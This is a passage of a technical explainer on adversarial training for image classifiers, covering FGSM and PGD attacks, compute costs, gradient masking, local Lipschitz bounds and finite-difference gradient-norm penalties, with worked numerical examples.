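# Finite-difference approximations to worst-case gradient norms in adversarial training: cost and fidelity

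## Adversarial training and the cost of finding the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Adversarial training first alters each training example in the way that raises the loss most, within a fixed size limit, and then adjusts the weights on the altered example. Searching for that alteration takes most of the computing time.

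An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, similar patterns raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training a larger network of the same kind partly on such patterns reduced the rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Random noise raises the loss through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects largely cancel, whereas an adversarial pattern changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, which is large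 for an image with thousands of pixels even when ε is too small to see.

A precise version needs a limit on the size of the perturbation. Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the weights and L(θ, x, y) is the loss. The perturbation ball of radius ε is the set of perturbations v whose norm ‖v‖ is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of v. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also requires x + v to be a valid image, with every pixel inside its permitted range.

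Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that is now standard:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

The inner maximisation, in brackets, gives the worst-case loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on that loss. The formula is appealing because a small worst-case loss guarantees that the loss is small for every perturbation in the ball.

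Training also needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem gives a way to compute this gradient by finding the worst v, holding it constant, and differentiating the loss at x + v, without differentiating through the search. Common networks have kinks, which violate the theorem's assumptions, and in practice the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily when they trained this way.

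Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. All practical methods approximate it, and the simplest treats the loss as linear.

### The best linear step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x. For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

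L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g·v

where g·v is the sum of the products gᵢvᵢ over all pixels. The first term does not depend on v, so the inner maximisation reduces to making g·v as large as possible with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. The answer is ε times the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\* and defined as the largest value of g·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the result as a lemma: to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖\*. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself.

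Both cases follow in a line or two. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each vᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε independently of the others. The product gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and full size, which gives

v = ε·sign(g), with a rise in loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Under an ℓ2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·v is at most ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, with equality when v points along g, so

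v = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a rise in loss of ε‖g‖₂

For an input with two pixels, loss gradient g = (3, −4) and perturbation size ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the linearised loss by 0.7. The ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by 0.5.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst perturbation at any radius, since the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because the first-order Taylor expansion is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, and higher-order terms may dominate at a finite radius. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the first-order term accounted for most of the damage. Mądry and colleagues found that at small radii the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to the result of a longer search. At large radii, however, the networks they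 trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to a multi-step attack. A sudden loss of such robustness partway through training is called catastrophic overfitting.

### Searching in several steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, corrects the linear step by taking many short ones and measuring the gradient afresh each time. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go uphill.) For an ℓ∞ ball, the update is

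vₜ₊₁ = Π( vₜ + α·sign(∇L(x + vₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇L(x + vₜ) is the input gradient at the current perturbed point, and Π is the projection back into the ball. For ℓ∞, the projection clips every coordinate to lie between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, the usual version replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks v to length ε if it is longer. The search normally begins at a random point in the ball. PGD-k means k such steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255, and Gowal and colleagues later used ten steps. Gowal and colleagues saw no significant gain from more steps, and cited earlier work in which fewer than seven often produced networks with misleading gradients.

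The loss surface has many peaks, so PGD could stop at a poor one. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This supports using PGD as a stand-in for the true maximum, though there could still be an isolated higher peak that gradient-based searches don't find.

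Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Stronger searches lowered the accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 networks from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, compared with 87.3% on clean test images.

### Counting passes

Comparisons of computation in this field usually count passes through the network. A forward pass computes the loss from the input, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to obtain gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. FGSM training uses two passes to compute the input gradient at x, then two more to compute the loss at x + v and update the weights. PGD-k training repeats the gradient computation k times before the update, for a total of 2k + 2 passes. *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also counts each pass as one unit.

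| Training method | Passes to find v | Passes to update weights | Total | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| FGSM (one step) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| PGD-3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-7 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 11 |

The last column is k + 1, the multiple that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give for PGD training in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. It treats all passes as equal, which slightly overstates the compute the search needs, because a backward pass that needs only the input gradient can skip the weight gradients. For a language model with N parameters processing D tokens, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts a forward pass plus an input-gradient pass at about 4ND arithmetic operations, against the usual estimate of 6ND for a full training step. Bartoldson,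 Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, accordingly put ten-step adversarial training at nine times the compute of ordinary training, where the pass count gives eleven.

More hardware gives only a limited speedup, because each PGD step starts from the perturbation that the previous step produced, so the steps for one example cannot run in parallel. Johnson and Rim (2026) observe this in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, and their timings rose linearly with k. A trainer also cannot store the perturbations and reuse them unchanged, because every update to the weights moves the worst point.

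The multiplier also applies to training that already takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They estimate from their scaling laws that matching human performance, which they put near 90% on attacked images, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations with current methods. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, since scale alone is impractical.

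### Testing robustness, and how gradients mislead

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, so evaluators use stronger attacks than those used in training. For example, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tests low-compute training methods with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack, the usual standard.

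AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that nobody would have to tune an attack to each new defence. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. It remains the accepted test. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes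 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 radius from RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the Bartoldson model in first place there.

Many of those gaps come from gradient masking, in which the model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, while harmful perturbations still exist. Suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 5 points above the wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then includes a factor of 1/(1 + e⁵), about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, so the same perturbations still fool it. But the factor becomes 1/(1 + e⁵⁰⁰), which rounds to zero in single precision. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the model appears to withstand the attack.

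Croce and Hein found this effect in a real CIFAR-10 model. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against their PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% against the full ensemble. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate.

Gradient masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two that did not. The paper also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. These signs are useful, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022)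 argues that they do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

A designer may build masking into a defence by accident, but training can also produce it, because the weights move towards whatever lowers the training loss. If a method saves computation by basing that loss on the gradient at one or two points, the weights can lower it by making the gradient small or misleading at those points without changing the model's behaviour in the rest of the ball. Masking can occur even when training uses a multi-step search. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training, and recorded 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

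### What could replace the search

A surrogate is a quantity that takes less compute than the inner maximisation and replaces it during training. How much robustness is lost depends on the kind of surrogate. A finite difference estimates the size of the gradient by taking the change in loss between two nearby points along one gradient direction and dividing it by the distance between them. A clean-input gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the gradient norm at the unperturbed input, and does not use the gradient anywhere else in the ball. An optimality condition is an equation that the true worst perturbation must satisfy, so a method can try to compute a perturbation that satisfies it directly, ideally in a single step.

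## The worst-case gradient norm and what it bounds

The first-order estimate of an attack's damage, ε‖g‖\*, depends only on the gradient at the clean input. The gradient can change inside the perturbation ball, so a gentle slope at x does not rule out a steep one a short distance away. The worst-case gradient norm is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball:

G(x, ε) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of ‖∇L(x + v)‖\*

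The weights and the label stay fixed. For an ℓ∞ ball, G is the largest ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

The clean-input gradient norm is the special case G(x, 0), and it cannot exceed G(x, ε). The point in the ball with the highest loss need not be the point with the largest gradient norm, so the worst-case loss and G can occur at different inputs. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |L(a) − L(b)| / ‖a − b‖ over all pairs of inputs a and b. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard result that, for the ℓ2 norm on a convex domain, this constant equals the largest gradient norm in the domain. Since a ball is convex, G(x, ε) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss within that ball, and many papers call it the local Lipschitz constant.

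That result assumes a differentiable function. Most networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and have no gradient at the kink at z = 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds, for any norm, if the maximum at a kink runs over all averages of the gradients just around it. Software can return the wrong gradient at a kink. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of ReLU there to 0. Jordan and Dimakis also showed that almost every ReLU network avoids this problem.

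### Bounding the loss rise

Take any perturbation v in the ball and move in a straight line from x to x + v. By the mean value theorem, there is a point on that line, x + sv with s between 0 and 1, where

L(x + v) − L(x) = ∇L(x + sv)·v

The definition of the dual norm caps the right-hand side at ‖∇L(x + sv)‖\*‖v‖. The first factor is at most G, because x + sv is in the ball, and the second is at most ε. Therefore

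L(x + v) − L(x) ≤ ε·G(x, ε)

A bound on G itself needs the curvature. Let H be the Hessian of the loss, and let K be the largest size it reaches in the ball, where the size of H means the largest ‖Hu‖\* over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Moving from x to x + v changes the gradient by at most K‖v‖, so the triangle inequality gives

G(x, ε) ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖\* + εK

Substituting this into the previous bound limits the increase in loss to ε‖∇L(x)‖\* + ε²K. Integrating the slope along the path tightens the second term to ½ε²K, because the gradient can reach its largest value only at the end of the path. Both curvature bounds require a twice-differentiable loss. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at each kink, and the jump does not appear in the Hessian on either side.

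### A quadratic example

Let the loss along a single input coordinate be ℓ(v) = v + (c/2)v², with ε = 0.1. Its gradient is 1 + cv, and its curvature has magnitude |c|.

| | c = 20 | c = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input gradient norm | 1 | 1 |
| G | 3, at v = 0.1 | 3, at v = −0.1 |
| Upper bound ε·G | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First-order estimate of the rise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Actual loss rise | 0.2, at v = 0.1 | 0.025, at v = 0.05 |

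The two losses have the same clean-input gradient norm and the same G, but the actual rise differs by a factor of eight. With c = 20, the slope steepens as the loss rises, so the steep part adds to the rise. With c = −20, the steep part is on the other side, where the loss falls to −0.2. On the rising side, the slope shrinks to zero at v = 0.05 and then turns negative. FGSM would step to v = 0.1, where the loss is back at its clean value, so its estimate of the rise would be zero.

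A small G is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small rise in the loss, because G also limits falls in the loss, which do not affect the inner maximisation. A method that reduces G may use some of the model's capacity to flatten slopes that no attacker would exploit.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on G. If an attack raises the loss by r, then G must be at least r/ε. In the first case the loss rises by 0.2, so G must be at least 2, and its true value is 3.

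### Why G is hard to compute

Using G replaces maximising the loss over the ball with maximising the gradient norm, which is harder. PGD needs one input gradient per step to increase the loss, whereas increasing the gradient norm requires differentiating a gradient at each step, which means double backpropagation. Luo and colleagues use this kind of search to check the Lipschitz constants of single activation functions. In a large network, the search can stop at a local maximum, as PGD can, so it gives only a lower bound on G. For the output scores of a ReLU network, the search also has no direction to follow between kinks, because the scores are linear there and their second derivatives are zero.

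Results from complexity theory suggest that no algorithm will avoid the difficulty in general. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact global Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended this to every ℓp norm, for networks with only two layers. With three layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so one can compute the constant exactly by checking every region. With d inputs (784 for an MNIST image), l layers and n units per hidden layer, there can be on the order of n^((l−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues showed that this brute-force method is essentially optimal, assuming a standard conjecture about how long hard logic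 problems take to solve.

The problem is still hard when restricted to one ball. Jordan and Dimakis proved, assuming the same conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. These are worst-case results over all possible networks, and the problem may be easier for a trained network.

### Guarantees from local gradients

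An upper bound on the largest gradient in a ball can certify a prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Let mⱼ be the margin over class j at x, and let Mⱼ(R) be the largest dual gradient norm of that margin in a ball of radius R. The prediction then cannot change under any perturbation of size up to

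max over R of min( min over j of mⱼ / Mⱼ(R), R )

To change the prediction to class j, a perturbation must reduce the margin by mⱼ, and within the ball the margin falls by at most Mⱼ(R) per unit of distance. The outer min caps the certified distance at R because Mⱼ(R) bounds the gradient only inside the ball. A larger R allows a larger certified distance but also raises Mⱼ(R), so the best R balances these two effects. For a linear classifier the guarantee is exact.

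A global constant needs computing only once, but it is determined by the sharpest changes in the classifier, and an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply only between them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guarantees that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained from a global bound were on average between 13% and 69% of those from a local one. Global bounds become very weak in deeper networks. Virmaux and Scaman computed extremely large upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and could not tell whether the true constant was also large.

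Hein and Andriushchenko derived usable forms of the local guarantee only for kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth. Their kernel bound was also loose. For one MNIST classifier, the average certified ℓ2 distance was 0.045, while the perturbations that changed its predictions averaged 3.12.

### Sampling the gradient

For large networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave up the guarantee and estimated the largest gradient norm statistically. Their score, CLEVER, uses the same ratio of margin to largest gradient norm. To estimate the denominator, they draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient norm of the margin at each and keep the largest, then repeat this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent samples can follow only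 three families of distribution, and one of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. They fit that distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as the estimate. The fit passed statistical tests for nearly all images.

The procedure computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, while a PGD-10 attack computes ten. The procedure can evaluate a finished network but is far too slow for training.

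A CLEVER score should be smaller than any perturbation that fools the network. Weng and colleagues checked this on ImageNet using Carlini and Wagner's strong ℓ2 attack. For two of three networks, at most 4% of images could be attacked successfully with a perturbation smaller than the score. For the third, Inception-v3, the figure was up to 25%, although the differences between perturbation size and score were fairly small.

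In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound need not be a valid bound. In his counterexample, a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely affects the predictions, but the gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, and random samples almost never land on a step. CLEVER therefore estimates a gradient norm of zero and rates the network as highly robust. Because the staircase is discontinuous, it violates CLEVER's assumptions, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired.

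Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an evaluator who knows about the rounding can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. With this correction, adding a coarse rounding step to an ImageNet network lowered its average score against the easiest rival class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer inflated the score. This answers the staircase example but does not restore the guarantee. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows the cause can remove it, and his concern was that CLEVER gives no warning when the cause is unknown.

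The same follow-up replaced the largest gradient norm with the curvature bound, computed from the gradient at the clean input and a sampled estimate of the largest Hessian norm. On a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, neither version was consistently better. The curvature version gave the higher score for 82% of images against the most likely rival class, but for only 24% against a random one.

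Jordan and Dimakis could measure such errors directly because they computed the local constant exactly for small networks. They did this by writing it as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The table gives their results for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, in ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1.

| Method | Result | Mean time (seconds) | Error against exact value |
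|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of randomly sampled gradients | Lower bound | 0.33 | −42% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 | −37% |
| Mixed-integer program | Exact | 69.2 | 0% |
| Same program without whole-number limits | Upper bound | 0.23 | +39% |
| FastLip (bounds each layer in turn) | Upper bound | 0.002 | +63% |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% |

An estimate that is 37% too low makes a network look more robust than it is. On a synthetic dataset, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high and FastLip's was 388% too high, so multiplying by a fixed factor would not correct either method.

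The exact method is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) extends the layer-by-layer approach to larger networks. Its method gave the tightest upper bounds for ℓ∞ balls among the approximate methods it compared, and ran much faster than the exact program.

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant while small networks trained on synthetic data. FGSM training kept it lower than any other regularisation method they tried, while a penalty on the squared weights made it higher than no regularisation. In that experiment, training against a rise in the loss also reduced the largest gradient, although the quadratic example shows that it does not have to.

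### When a small gradient protects the prediction

A bound on the rise in loss is not enough to show whether the prediction changes. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019), who went on to train networks with a finite-difference penalty, give conditions under which it cannot change. Their loss ℓ(x) is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is negative exactly when the classifier is right. More generally, they let ℓ₀ be a threshold below which the classifier is always right; for this loss, ℓ₀ is zero.

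The first part of their Proposition 2.2 uses the global Lipschitz constant of the loss, written Λ here. The loss must rise by ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) before the prediction can change, and it rises by at most Λ per unit of distance, so a successful perturbation must have size at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/Λ.

The second part replaces Λ with information about the particular input. It needs a limit on how far the loss can rise above its linear approximation, which Finlay and Oberman call the modulus of continuity:

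ω(ε) = max over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·v ]

The loss at x + v is then at most ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε). If this total is below ℓ₀, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction.

Three things together make the condition easy to meet:

- **A large loss gap.** The difference ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is the room the loss has to rise. Ordinary training widens it by lowering the loss.
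- **A small gradient at the clean input.** A gradient penalty can bring this about.
- **A small linearisation error ω(ε).** A small gradient at x does not ensure this, because the loss may bend upwards nearby.

Unlike G, ω counts only upward errors. In the quadratic example, ω is 0.1 for c = 20, which gives an exact bound of 0.2 on the loss rise. For c = −20, ω is zero and the bound is 0.1. The bound from G was 0.3 in both cases. A small G limits the clean-input gradient and the linearisation error at x, which is at most 2εG, but it has no bearing on the loss gap.

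Finlay and Oberman measured these quantities on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary network, the ℓ2 gradient norm of their loss averaged 3.05 and reached 122.34, and ω(0.5) was 1.80. After PGD-7 training at 8/255, the average fell to 0.40, the maximum to 2.52 and ω(0.5) to 0.02. For the PGD-trained network, the global constant gave an average safe ℓ2 distance of 0.18 and the local condition gave 0.55, while the closest successful attacks were at an average distance of 0.74. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the global constant certified nothing at any radius.

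These distances are estimates rather than certificates, because Finlay and Oberman estimated both Λ and ω by sampling and fitting extreme-value distributions, as in CLEVER. The resulting bound failed on some test images.

### Defensive distillation: small gradients without robustness

Defensive distillation, a well-known failed defence, shows why the gradient alone can be meaningless. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained one network at a high temperature T, a number that divides the network's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. They then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, at the same T, and set T back to 1 for use. With training at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10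 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. On MNIST, the success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained the result in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training the softmax receives the scores divided by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. Setting T back to 1 after training leaves the scores large. In their MNIST network the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients vanished. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing gradients and made two small changes to the attack. The attack then produced its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network the same attack succeeded on 86% of images, changing an average of 45 pixels,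 so distillation had added no security.

The earlier two-class example of gradient masking, in which the correct class leads by 5 points, shows what happens to each quantity. Suppose the model has one input and the lead falls by 100 points per unit of v, so that the prediction changes at v = 0.05. Let ε be 0.1 and use the cross-entropy loss, for which the threshold ℓ₀ is log 2, or about 0.69. Rescaling the scores then gives:

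| Scores multiplied by | Clean-input gradient norm | G | Loss gap | Loss rise | Safe distance (gap ÷ G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 99 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²¹³ | 10,000 | 0.69 | 500 | 0.00007 |

The bottom row corresponds to defensive distillation. The clean-input gradient has vanished, but G has grown a hundredfold, because the loss is flat at x and very steep beyond v = 0.05. A method that measured only the gradient at x would miss this problem, which measuring G would detect.

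In the top row, both gradient norms are small and the loss can rise by only 0.05, but the prediction still changes at v = 0.05 because the loss gap has shrunk too. Finlay and Oberman describe the same two extremes in terms of temperature. A very high temperature makes all the class probabilities equal and reduces the loss gap to zero, while a temperature near zero makes the Lipschitz constant go to infinity. Their guaranteed distance goes to zero in both limits.

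## Estimating the gradient norm from two loss values

Finlay and Oberman's condition requires a small gradient at the clean input, and the direct way to get one is to add the gradient's size to the training loss. With ℓ now standing for the ordinary training loss and g for its gradient at x, Finlay and Oberman minimise

average over examples of [ ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖\*² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square comes from replacing the hard limit on the perturbation with a soft one. Suppose an attacker may choose a perturbation of any size r but pays a cost of r²/(2δ) for it, where δ is a constant. To first order, the best direction gains r‖g‖\* − r²/(2δ). This is largest at r = δ‖g‖\*, where the gain is (δ/2)‖g‖\*². Finlay and Oberman prove that if the curvature is at most C, and δ is below 1/C, the penalty with λ = δ/(1 − δC) is an upper bound on the true gain.

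### Double backpropagation

To train on this loss, an optimiser needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. For the ℓ2 norm it is

∇θ‖g‖² = 2(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg

The matrix ∂g/∂θ contains one second derivative for each pair of input value and weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and a network with ten million weights, the matrix has about 30 billion entries. Double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, computes the matrix's product with g without building the matrix.

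Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, explains the method as ordinary backpropagation through a longer network. Computing g takes a forward pass through the L layers and then a backward pass to the input. Together, these two passes form a network of twice the depth whose output is g. Differentiating g means going back through the backward pass and then through the forward pass. Etmann counts the multiplications by a layer's weights, which take most of the time, and gets 4L − 1 per update, compared with 2L − 1 for ordinary training. For a 20-layer network, that is 79 instead of 39.

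A doubling is not prohibitive in itself, but Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks. Researchers have since trained transformers with exact gradient penalties. The finite-difference method that Finlay and Oberman used instead was roughly 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and roughly 50% faster on their CIFAR-10 networks.

In ReLU networks, the exact penalty is also discontinuous, because the gradient jumps whenever a change in the input or the weights switches a unit on or off. Etmann argues that this matters little in practice, because averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps.

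### The algorithm step by step

For a unit vector d and a small step h, the difference quotient (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h approximates the slope g·d. If d points along g, that slope is ‖g‖₂. Finlay and Oberman use this in each training update as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient g with a forward and a backward pass.
2. Normalise it to d = g/‖g‖₂, or set d to zero if g is zero.
3. Detach d, so that the software treats it as a constant and does not differentiate through the first two steps.
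4. Evaluate the loss at x + hd.
5. Compute q = (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h and square it.
6. Average ℓ(x) + λq² over the batch, with the factor of ½ absorbed into λ, and backpropagate to the weights.

If the loss is linear with the earlier gradient g = (3, −4), then d = (0.6, −0.8), a step of h = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.05, and q = 5, which is the ℓ2 norm of g. Without the normalisation, the step would have length h‖g‖₂, so the approximation would be worst where the gradient is largest.

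The weight gradient of the penalty is

∇θ(q²) = (2q/h)·[ ∇θℓ(x + hd) − ∇θℓ(x) ]

so only first derivatives are needed. The factor q differs between examples and is unknown until step 4. Standard software therefore runs a backward pass from the clean loss twice, first to get g and later to get the weight gradients. With the forward and backward passes at x + hd, this makes five passes in all, one more than FGSM training and 2.5 times ordinary training.

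Etmann calculates that double backpropagation takes only about twice as many operations as ordinary training, so the number of operations does not explain why finite differences ran faster. A likelier reason is that software libraries run ordinary passes more efficiently than they compute second derivatives.

### Why d can stay fixed

The direction d depends on the weights, so treating it as a constant leaves out part of the derivative of q. The omitted part is

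∇ℓ(x + hd)·(∂d/∂θ)

Because d always has length 1, a change in the weights can only rotate it, so ∂d/∂θ is perpendicular to d. As h goes to zero, ∇ℓ(x + hd) approaches g, which is parallel to d, so its dot product with ∂d/∂θ goes to zero. At a finite step, the gradient at x + hd differs from g by about hHd, where H is the Hessian of the loss at x. The omitted part is therefore about h(Hd)·(∂d/∂θ), which shrinks in proportion to h.

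Among all unit vectors, d gives the largest slope, so rotating d slightly does not change the slope to first order. Danskin's theorem rests on the same reasoning.

### The version for ℓ∞ attacks

For ℓ∞ perturbations the dual norm is ℓ1, and Finlay and Oberman use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. Dividing by √N gives d unit length. For g = (3, −4), the slope along d is 7/√2, or about 4.95, and in general

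q ≈ ‖g‖₁/√N, so q² ≈ ‖g‖₁²/N

Detaching d loses even less here, because the signs stay constant under small weight changes unless a component of g crosses zero.

Because of the division by N, the same λ gives a weaker penalty on larger images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same λ penalises ‖g‖₁² only 1/49 as strongly. The step also changes each input value by much less than h. With h = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, each value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.00018, about 1/174 of the usual radius of 8/255.

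### What the error does

For a smooth loss and the ℓ2 version of d, a Taylor expansion gives

q = ‖g‖₂ + (h/2)·dᵀHd + terms in h² and higher powers

where dᵀHd is the curvature of the loss along d. The quadratic example from the previous section, ℓ(v) = v + (c/2)v², has no higher terms, so q is exactly 1 + ch/2.

| | c = 20 | c = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input gradient norm | 1 | 1 |
| q at h = 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
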